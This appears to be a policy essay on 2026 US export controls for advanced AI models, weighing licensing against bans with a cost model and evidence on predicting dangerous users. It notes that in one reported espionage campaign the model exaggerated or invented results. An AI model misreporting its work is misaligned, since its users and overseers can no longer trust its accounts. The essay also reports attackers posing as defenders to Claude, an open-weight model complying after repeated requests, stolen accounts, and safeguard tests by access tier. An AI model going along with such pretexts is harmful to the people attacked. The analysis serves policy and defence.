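Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department inform a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

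The regulation fits the order badly because it concerns military intelligence in a specified set of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities give the department some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

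A more basic objection is that nobody may have exported anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

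Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the order had a plausible legal framework. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model's answer helps somebody build a controlled cyber weapon, the answer might qualify as technology, and Anthropic sends it to the user. *Harvard Law Review* finds two problems with this theory. The letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs, and the export bureau has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

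Commerce might also argue that anyone who can question Fable 5 can gradually extract it through distillation, which means training a rival model on a huge number of its answers. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though skilled engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories distil its models on a large scale, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that the department was stretching its existing rules.

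A court nearly had to rule on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which builds software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion is an American company, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what export law allows. It asked the judge to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

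Legion dropped the suit after its access returned, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* produced no ruling on whether using a model remotely is an export. A short ban is hard to challenge in court because the government can end the case by ending the ban. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said that until there are clear rules, every company building on American AI faces the same threat of disruption.

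### Readmission by list

The government restored access to Mythos 5 by organisation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June, two weeks after the first. The letter exempted the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place.

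Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5, which had more, stayed off. This order makes sense if officials trusted the people on the list more than they trusted the safeguards. Nationality no longer mattered inside a listed organisation. A French engineer at one of these companies could use Mythos 5, while an American freelancer still could not use even Fable 5.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff to help officials run tests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported Lutnick's announcement that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and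 approve Fable 5".

OpenAI also limited access to a model, but it did so at the government's request and had received no export order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved, and it did not name them. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own risk threshold and that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

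A list of 20 customers excludes more people than a ban on foreign nationals, because it also leaves out nearly every American. But the list was easy to enforce, since OpenAI only had to give 20 customers access, whereas Anthropic would have had to identify the foreign nationals among its enormous existing user base. A list is also quick to correct if one customer turns out to be a mistake. Its weakness is that neither the government nor OpenAI published criteria for getting on it, so a hospital that wanted access could not have known what to show.

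### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed a related order ten days before Lutnick's first letter. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also directs agencies to help defenders obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

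One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section, so it does not necessarily conflict with Lutnick's letter. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers, and Lutnick claimed his from export law. The government could therefore run a voluntary scheme while keeping the option of a compulsory one. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that this amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now risk crossing the White House.

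The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified gaps in the voluntary approach. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The framework was due by 1 August. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the administration still had not published it by mid-October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

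### Chips and the headquarters test

In November the Commerce Department returned to remote access, this time by regulating hardware. AI companies often rent computing power in distant data centres, so a Chinese company can use advanced American chips without importing any. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

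Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

The legal basis is stronger than it was in June because the licence covers a chip and its intended use, and a chip is a physical item that crosses borders. Commerce does not have to argue that renting a computer over the internet is itself an export. It comes closer to that argument with data centres that were already serving these customers, which need a licence within 90 days to continue or they "face future export restrictions".

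The rule requires licences for a category of customers, defined by where they are headquartered, but officials review each application on its facts. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that the department is open to granting licences. For most chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates, which also need a licence, officials presume approval. So a licence requirement can be close to a ban or a formality, depending on what officials presume. The department has not said which factors it will weigh for data centres.

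Enforcement should also be easier. A supplier has far fewer data centres to check than Anthropic had users, and it can ask each one about its customers before shipping. If a data centre will not or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary, which gives data centres a reason to disclose what they know. In June, by contrast, the duty fell on Anthropic, which did not have the information it needed and had only hours to act.

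The location of a company's headquarters is still only a rough indicator of the danger it poses. The rule covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer if it buys enough computing power to reach the threshold, unless it uses that power only for a commercial recommender system and files the required information. It does not cover a Chinese national who works for a German company, or a Chinese company that stays below the threshold. Owners can also hide behind intermediaries, although suppliers are supposed to look for indirect control. Data centres that already serve these customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the department has not explained what happens to one that applies in time but has no licence by then.

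## When a licence does better than a ban, and when it does not

The June ban shut out a great many harmless people and missed some dangerous ones. Every general rule does this to some extent, and officials who assess people individually make mistakes too. The choice between a ban and a licence therefore depends partly on which one's mistakes do less harm. Legal theorists have long debated a very similar choice, between rules and standards.

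### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from standards, whose content courts or officials settle afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. Somebody has to work out how fast is too fast in either case, but lawmakers do it once for a rule, while drivers and courts do it repeatedly for a standard. Rules therefore tend to work better when the same situation comes up thousands of times, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

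A category ban is a rule, but a licence can be a rule or a standard. A shall-issue licence with a fixed checklist is a more detailed rule, while a may-issue licence is closer to a standard, because applicants learn what the criteria mean only when a reviewer applies them. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from when its content is settled. An opponent of the ban on foreign nationals could therefore have asked for a more detailed rule, such as one that exempted allied hospitals, without wanting to give officials more discretion.

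Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, defends some rules that fit their purpose badly. On his account, a rule is a generalisation that officials follow even where it gives the wrong answer. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is a rough test of who will drive responsibly. It excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. An official who could ignore the age limit might correct those mistakes, but would also make new ones by misjudging who is careful.

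Schauer compares rules with individual judgement by how many mistakes each produces overall. If following the rule produces six mistakes in a thousand cases and individual judgement produces ten, it makes sense to choose the rule, even though each of the six looks avoidable on its own. Officials may also underestimate how often they are wrong, which is a reason to limit their discretion in advance. Schauer thinks the right choice depends on the officials and the setting, and complains that legal theorists too often take for granted that judges are fit to revise rules.

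His other argument for rules is about authority. Even if Congress could improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, he argues, that doesn't mean Congress should have the power to do so. Similarly, someone could accept that an AI company's reviewers are accurate and still object to a private company deciding who may use the best defensive tools, and better screening wouldn't answer that objection.

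There are compromises between a rigid rule and open discretion. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, suggests letting officials and citizens soften a rule where it is too strict. OpenAI does this in Daybreak Red by making exceptions for individuals, although individuals can't apply for them. Sunstein also favours "privately adaptable" rules, which give people entitlements without specifying the outcome. Anthropic's limit of 75 users in Red Team Access is a partial example, because the licensee chooses which members of its testing team get access.

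### A model of the costs

Schauer's counts of six and ten mistakes can be compared only if each mistake does about the same damage. He recognises this elsewhere in the article, where he multiplies the frequency of errors by their harm. That step is essential for AI access because a security tester may lose a few days' work to a false refusal, while a false approval may lead to a hospital being shut down.

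A simple model compares open access, a ban and a licence using six quantities:

- p is the share of applicants who would misuse access.
- H is the expected harm from each misuser who gets access.
- B is the benefit from each legitimate user who gets access, including the benefit to other people.
- s is the share of misusers whom the screening refuses.
- t is the share of legitimate users whom it approves.
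- c is the cost of screening one applicant.

The average value per applicant is then:

- Open access: (1 − p)B − pH
- Ban: 0
- Licence: (1 − p)tB − p(1 − s)H − c

Open access brings all of the benefit and all of the harm, and a ban brings neither. A licensing scheme loses some of the benefit when it wrongly refuses applicants, allows some of the harm when it wrongly approves them, and costs money to run.

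Suppose that 1 applicant in 10,000 is a misuser, a legitimate user's access is worth $1,000, and screening costs $50. Screening refuses 90% of misusers and approves 95% of legitimate users. All of these numbers are invented, as are the values of H in the table.

| Regime | False approvals per million applicants | False refusals per million applicants | Value per applicant if H is $100,000 | If H is $10 million | If H is $200 million |
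|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100 | 0 | $990 | About $0 | −$19,000 |
| Licence | 10 | About 50,000 | $899 | $800 | −$1,100 |
| Ban | 0 | 999,900 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If H is $50 million, one false approval costs as much as 50,000 false refusals, so the number of mistakes is not enough to choose between policies. Open access would always rank best by that number alone, with 100 mistakes per million.

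Open access is best while H is below about $1.1 million. At that point, the harm that screening prevents equals the benefit it blocks plus its cost, so H = [(1 − p)(1 − t)B + c] / ps. A licence is best from there up to about $90 million, where H = [(1 − p)tB − c] / p(1 − s). Above that, a ban is best because the few misusers who get through do more harm than all the legitimate users do good.

If licensing were impossible, the choice would switch from open access to a ban at about $10 million of harm. For harms between $1.1 million and $10 million, a licence restricts a capability that would otherwise be open to everyone. Between $10 million and $90 million, it gives licence holders access to a capability that would otherwise be banned. This may be why some people see licensing as a burden and others as a concession.

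A licence can be the best option at some level of harm only if screening is accurate and cheap enough that c is less than (1 − p)B(s + t − 1). With the invented numbers, a licence is never best if screening costs more than about $850 per applicant. It is also never best if s and t add up to 1 or less, and deciding by coin toss gives a sum of exactly 1.

The same condition supports banning some uses outright. Extortion has no legitimate benefit, so B is zero and any money spent on screening would be wasted. Anthropic's ban on extortion in every tier therefore makes sense.

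When misusers are rare, even fairly accurate screening refuses mostly innocent people. In the example, only about one refused applicant in 556 is a misuser, so a refusal is very weak evidence that somebody is dangerous. Real screening may also be much less accurate than 90%.

The model can justify banning a class of people while licensing everyone else. If H is $10 million, a ban does better than a licence for any class in which more than about 1 member in 1,100 is a misuser. More than 99.9% of the people in such a class could be innocent, and the model doesn't show whether refusing them is fair. The model also assumes that a ban costs nothing to enforce, which was far from true of the June order.

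### Estimating the harm

Nobody has good figures for H, but a regulator doesn't need an exact one. In the example, a licence is best over a range of H whose upper end is about 80 times its lower end. The regulator can also estimate p and H together, as the expected harm per applicant. A licence is best when that figure is between about $111 and $9,000.

Unlikely disasters can account for most of the average harm. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that a typical misuser would do $1 million of harm and a 10% chance that the figure is $2 billion. The average is about $201 million, which would justify a ban, although the most likely value would justify open access. A colleague who gives the worse case a 1% chance gets an average of about $21 million and should prefer a licence. Both officials think $1 million is the most likely figure, and a short record of minor incidents wouldn't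 show which of them is right.

An AI company pays for screening and receives some of the benefit as revenue, but most of the harm from misuse falls on strangers. The company may therefore approve more people than is good for the public. If courts made it pay for all of the harm, it might refuse too many, because it receives only some of the benefit.

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that governments consider a "safe harbor", or conditional legal protection, for developers that authorise users to access a defined range of dual-use capabilities. This could encourage a cautious company to approve more defenders. But the conditions would have to be strict, or the company would have less reason to screen users carefully.

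### Harms too large to average

Some people reject this kind of averaging when a single failure would be intolerable. Suppose a million people apply for access under the same invented numbers. One hundred are misusers, and ten of them get licences. Each of the ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $50 billion, so H is $50 million. Under the model, a licence is better than a ban because it is worth about $400 million in total after subtracting the expected harm, but it carries about a 1% chance of the disaster.

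A government might accept that risk if the loss were purely financial. If the disaster were an engineered pandemic that killed millions, many people would say that no amount of saved working time could justify it. The average is also less reassuring when a country takes the gamble only once and may not recover from a loss. A casino can rely on averages because it takes thousands of bets.

One reply is to count very large harms at more than their monetary cost. This keeps the model but raises H, and somebody still has to choose the weighting. A stricter approach is to cap the chance of disaster and maximise the benefit within that cap. If the cap is 1 in 1,000, the licence in the example can take only about 100,000 applicants, however much the other 900,000 would gain.

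The number of licences therefore matters, which is easy to miss if we look only at the value per applicant. It also gives companies a reason to make applicants show that they need access. Need is poor evidence of whether an applicant is dangerous, but a company that can safely approve only a few users should choose those whose access does the most good. Anthropic chose the Project Glasswing partners on roughly this basis.

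A ban doesn't remove the risk either, because the developer's employees can still misuse the model and a spy can steal it. A ban can even make a disaster more likely if defenders would have used the capability to prevent it. This matters particularly in cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes find and repair a flaw within days. Biological defences usually take longer, because a new vaccine needs testing and manufacture.

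The objection is therefore strongest against licensing capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and are of little use for defence, and much weaker when withholding a capability would leave the same catastrophe easier to cause.

### Attackers learn the test

In the model, the share of misusers and the accuracy of screening are fixed, but both can change once people know how the licence works. Some misusers won't apply if they have to show a passport. Those who still apply may be better prepared and more dangerous than those who don't.

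If misusers learn which documents to forge, the share of them that screening refuses could fall from 90% to 50%. In the example, the point at which a ban becomes better would drop from about $90 million to $18 million. If screening refused 99%, that point would rise to about $900 million. For very dangerous capabilities, small changes in the share of misusers who get through matter far more than the cost of the paperwork.

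Clear rules make this problem worse. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when it is easier to find out what the rule requires. A published checklist helps impostors for the same reason.

Attackers can also avoid the screening by stealing an approved account. If they stole about one approved account in 95,000, they would double the number of misusers with access in the example. The limit at which a ban becomes better than the licence would then be about $45 million. Even if the screening caught every dishonest applicant, the stolen accounts would leave that limit at about $90 million. *Asymmetry by Design* therefore recommends monitoring what authorised users do with dual-use capabilities, as well as authenticating them.

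Monitoring, unlike screening, reduces the harm a misuser does after getting access (H). If a company can usually cut an attacker off halfway through, H falls by about half and the licence remains worthwhile for capabilities twice as dangerous. This works only if the attack is slow enough to interrupt. A working exploit is useful to an attacker even if the company closes the account a minute later.

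### What attackers can get elsewhere

The model also assumes that a refused misuser does no harm. If the same person can download an equally capable AI model, refusing access prevents no harm. H should therefore include only the extra harm that access makes possible.

If a refused misuser could still do 80% of the harm with another model, the threshold at which a licence becomes better than open access would rise from $1.1 million to about $5.6 million, and the threshold at which a ban becomes better than a licence would rise from $90 million to about $450 million. Substitutes weaken the case for any restriction, especially a ban. The security specialists who criticised the June order made essentially this argument.

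Legitimate users can switch models too, so they lose less when refused. If they kept 80% of their benefit by switching, the licence would be best between about $3.3 million and $70 million. The range is narrower than before because the $50 screening cost now preserves a smaller benefit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how quickly substitutes arrive. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported in June that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had put the gap at perhaps 5 to 7 months.

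AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks on whole networks. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

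Safeguards barely slowed the two open-weight models tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. At advertised prices, a full-length network run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse than GLM-5.2. An attacker who is refused a licence can therefore turn to an open-weight model and afford many more attempts for the same money.

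These tests don't establish that open-weight models will always catch up so fast. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. If the same gap held, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

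In cybersecurity, a licence is more attractive than a ban when open-weight models take several months to match restricted ones. Licensed defenders get a head start of several months over attackers. If a ban covers everyone, defenders may have to wait for the same open-weight model as the attackers.

The advantage depends on approving defenders quickly. Anthropic's target for Red Team Access is a two-week review, which uses up more than a tenth of a four-month lead. Companies should also relax each restriction as downloadable models catch up, because screening then takes defenders' time and money while preventing very little harm. AISI tested only cyber capabilities, so its estimate doesn't show how long a licence for dangerous biology would remain useful.

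## How well dangerous people can be identified in advance

A licence protects the public only if reviewers can tell misusers from everyone else. In the cost model, screening refuses 90% of misusers and approves 95% of legitimate users, but these rates were assumed without evidence. Psychiatrists, courts and security agencies have tried for decades to predict who will do harm, and their results are well short of these rates.

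### Why most alarms are false

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous people it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless people it clears. A reviewer looking at a flagged applicant needs to know something else, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who really are dangerous. If p is the share of dangerous people among everyone tested, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

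The result depends heavily on p. The table shows the results of one test, with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, for three groups of a million people each.

| Share who are dangerous | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100 | 96,000 | 132,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 148,500 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | About 150,000 | 0.05% |

In the last group, the test flags about 1,900 people for every misuser it finds. To be right about half the people it flags while still finding the same share of misusers, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 12,500 harmless applicants.

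High overall accuracy can hide a failure to identify misusers. If 1 applicant in 10,000 is a misuser, a reviewer who approves everybody makes the right decision 99.99% of the time but stops no misusers.

False alarms do less damage if they lead only to a second review. But the second reviewer needs new information, because someone who reads the same form will mostly repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

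### What violence risk tools achieve

Psychiatrists and prison services estimate whether someone will be violent using structured tools, which typically score the person's history and current condition. The best-known review of these tools, by Fazel and colleagues in the *BMJ* in 2012, combined 73 samples covering 24,827 people. A median of 41% of those whom a violence tool rated as moderate or high risk went on to offend violently, while a median of 91% of those rated as low risk did not. The tools were much better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones, partly because most people in the samples did not reoffend violently.

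*A Critical Review of Research Methods* (Pistone, 2012) criticised that review and argued that psychologists could predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. That may be true, but any added trait would have to improve predictions for people the researchers had not studied.

A later review from Fazel's group, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), shows little sign of major improvement. It examined 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. Most of the studies measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. For the four tools with enough good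 data on violence, the pooled AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72.

Only nine studies reported the figures a licensing officer would want. For violent reoffending, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 80% and specificity from 55% to 85%, so the test in the table above combines the highest sensitivity with the highest specificity. Positive predictive value ranged from 30% to 74%.

Even these results may overstate the tools' accuracy. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias. Only one study checked *calibration*, meaning whether about 20% of people given a 20% risk reoffended. Nearly all the studies counted recorded offences, so they missed violence that never reached the police.

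An AI company would find it much harder than psychiatric clinicians do to predict who is dangerous. About 12% of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals are reconvicted of violence within two years, 1,200 times the misuse rate assumed in the cost model. Clinicians have also had months or years to observe these patients. A company reviewing a stranger's application has some documents and a description of the work, but no large set of past applicants with known outcomes to test its judgement on.

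### Clearances and insiders

Security clearance is a closer comparison, because agencies are looking for a very rare kind of betrayal among people who mostly have clean records. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a fairly accurate lie-detector test. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent employees failed, 8 of the spies would pass.

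Real cases show the same weakness. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while spying. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government scientist with authorised access to the bacterium.

Such cases can't show how accurate vetting is overall. Agencies never learn whether the people they refused would have betrayed them, and some of the spies they approved may never be found. Vetting may also deter spies from applying, a benefit that would not appear in the records.

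Investigators of insider threats, meaning harm by people with authorised access, often start with a known offender and look back for warning signs such as debts, grievances or unusual downloads, and they usually find some. To turn those signs into a test, they would also have to count the loyal employees with debts and grievances, who far outnumber the offenders.

People also change after they pass screening. An employee may be honest when hired and become desperate or angry years later. The US government has therefore been moving from reviews every five or ten years towards continuous checks of clearance holders' records.

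### Court orders that remove guns

American "red flag" laws offer evidence on a different method, in which the authority waits for signs of danger and then acts against one person. These laws allow extreme risk protection orders, which *Balancing the Roles of Clinicians and Police in Separating Firearms from People* describes as civil orders under which police temporarily remove guns from someone who poses an imminent risk to himself or others. The person need not have broken any law.

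Swanson and colleagues (2017) studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut between 1999 and 2013 and estimated that the state had prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 removals. In *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated one suicide prevented for every 22 orders. They combined the suicides among people subject to orders in Connecticut with data on how often each method is fatal and which methods handgun owners in California had used. Pandya, Dodington and colleagues (2025) report in *Connecticut providers knowledge and attitudes towards use of extreme risk protection orders* that data from four states give a similar range of 17 to 23 orders.

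These estimates all depend on a model of what would have happened if people had kept their guns, because the orders were not assigned at random and researchers cannot identify who was saved.

In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) compared county-level suicides in four states that passed an extreme risk protection order law between 2018 and 2020, and no other new gun laws around the same time, with those in eight states that had no such law. The laws were associated with an estimated 675 fewer gun suicides and no measurable rise in suicides by other means. This makes it less likely that people switched methods, though something else about the four states could still explain part of the difference.

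If the estimate of one death prevented per 22 orders is right, about 21 of every 22 orders prevented no suicide. Many people will think the orders worthwhile anyway, because they are temporary and the alternative is a death. Some of the other 21 people may also have been in real danger and survived. But evidence about suicide doesn't show how well judges identify people who would attack others, which is the kind of prediction AI licensing would require.

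The orders also have an advantage over an application form, because somebody has seen the person do or say something alarming, often recently. In that way they are closer to expelling an AI user for suspicious conduct than to vetting a new applicant.

### What age, criminal record and nationality add

Group statistics carry some information. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, a plan for a review of AI in psychiatric risk assessment, lists being male, a young age at first offence and a history of substance use among the risk factors with consistent support. But tools that combine such factors with clinical observations reach an AUC of only around 0.7, so any single factor is probably a weak guide.

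Suppose a million people apply for access, 100 of them would misuse it, and 10% of applicants belong to a class whose members are five times as likely as other applicants to be misusers. These numbers are invented, and a fivefold difference would be large. The class would contain about 36 of the misusers, or about 1 in every 2,800 members. Banning the class would refuse 100,000 people to stop those 36, and the other 64 misusers could still apply.

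A criminal record may help predict ordinary fraud, but it is much less useful for identifying a government's hackers, because their own state has no reason to prosecute them. Youth is also an ambiguous sign, since a young attacker's CV can look the same as that of an honest applicant for a junior security job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, apparently based in Changsha, China, in which two of the operators were undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

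It is hard to tell from company reports whether nationality predicts misuse. Many of the cases Anthropic describes involve people in China, Russia or Iran, but the company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to calculate rates of misuse. Anthropic also doesn't offer its service in China or Russia, so anyone using it there has already broken a rule and is more likely to be investigated. A ban based on hostile states would have missed one of the other cases, a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and news organisations.

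Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Although this group was chosen because it was suspicious, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science and looked harmless. Some had notable dual-use potential.

Where someone works can be more informative than their nationality. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians but located the work at a military research institute. That combination led the company to investigate further. A rule based on nationality would not have distinguished this project from work on crop disease by someone from the same country.

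### What an identity check establishes

An identity check can confirm that a real person exists and that someone matching the document was present when the account was opened, but not what that person intends or who will use the account later.

The strongest case for checking users' claims comes from an attack in which Anthropic took users at their word. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Checking their employer would at least have forced them to use a real firm as cover. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The account is Anthropic's own, and the company also says Claude sometimes exaggerated its successes or invented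 results, which hampered the attackers.

Identity checks would also make it harder to open accounts in bulk, because convincing passports are much harder to obtain than email addresses. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models, and moved to a second pool of accounts when the first was banned.

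But a criminal can have genuine professional credentials. One attacker in the same report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, he had the kind of record that helps an honest researcher get a licence. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), individual researchers with a history of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify for Defense Access.

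Stolen accounts bypass the check because their requests appear to the AI company to come from the paying customer. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found a trade in stolen AI access, in which some criminals take customers' credentials and others resell them by subscription. One thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen credentials.

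A single account can also hide many users. Anthropic found that one account that appeared to have a single user was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to write a complete grant application for poxvirus research. Anthropic would have learned very little about that researcher by vetting the account holder.

In biology, even an honest answer about intentions may not reveal the danger. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists in its biological cases meant any harm, but it points out that the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which secretly developed biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An interviewer could have questioned one of these researchers carefully, correctly judged her sincere, and still failed to detect that she was working for a weapons programme.

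Anthropic concludes from these cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because classifiers can't reliably detect intent. The claim about classifiers is well supported, but it doesn't show that reviewers can detect intent. Reviewers can at least learn where the work will take place and who is responsible for it.

### Misuse by people who had access

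There is little evidence about misuse by approved users. The closest public case involved Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only selected organisations were supposed to have it. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that they succeeded partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that they still had access when the story came out. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyber attacks. The case is still a warning about insiders, because that person's job seems to have helped unapproved people gain access.

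Anthropic says none of the misuse it described between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit copying. This is mildly encouraging for licensing, but Fable 5 was open to the public with strong classifiers, so its record can't be attributed to vetting. The period also ended before Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October.

Attackers are interested in bypassing vetting. A Russian-speaking criminal whose stated goal was a pre-release Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. He never reached the model, but he stole credentials from one company that evaluates AI systems. Under a licensing scheme, attackers who can find out which organisations hold licences will know which ones are worth robbing.

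### Watching conduct after approval

Approving a user removes much of the automatic protection against misuse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards for ordinary accounts stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. If a criminal gets a Red Team licence, monitoring is the main defence left against most of what he might do.

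A user's conduct can be far stronger evidence than their application. Suppose that a pattern of activity appears in half of misusers' accounts but in only 1 in 10,000 legitimate accounts. Among a million users with 100 misusers, monitoring for it would produce about 50 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about one alarm in three would be correct, compared with about one in 1,900 for the screening test in the table. These rates are also invented, and a real pattern might be much less distinctive, especially among penetration testers, whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

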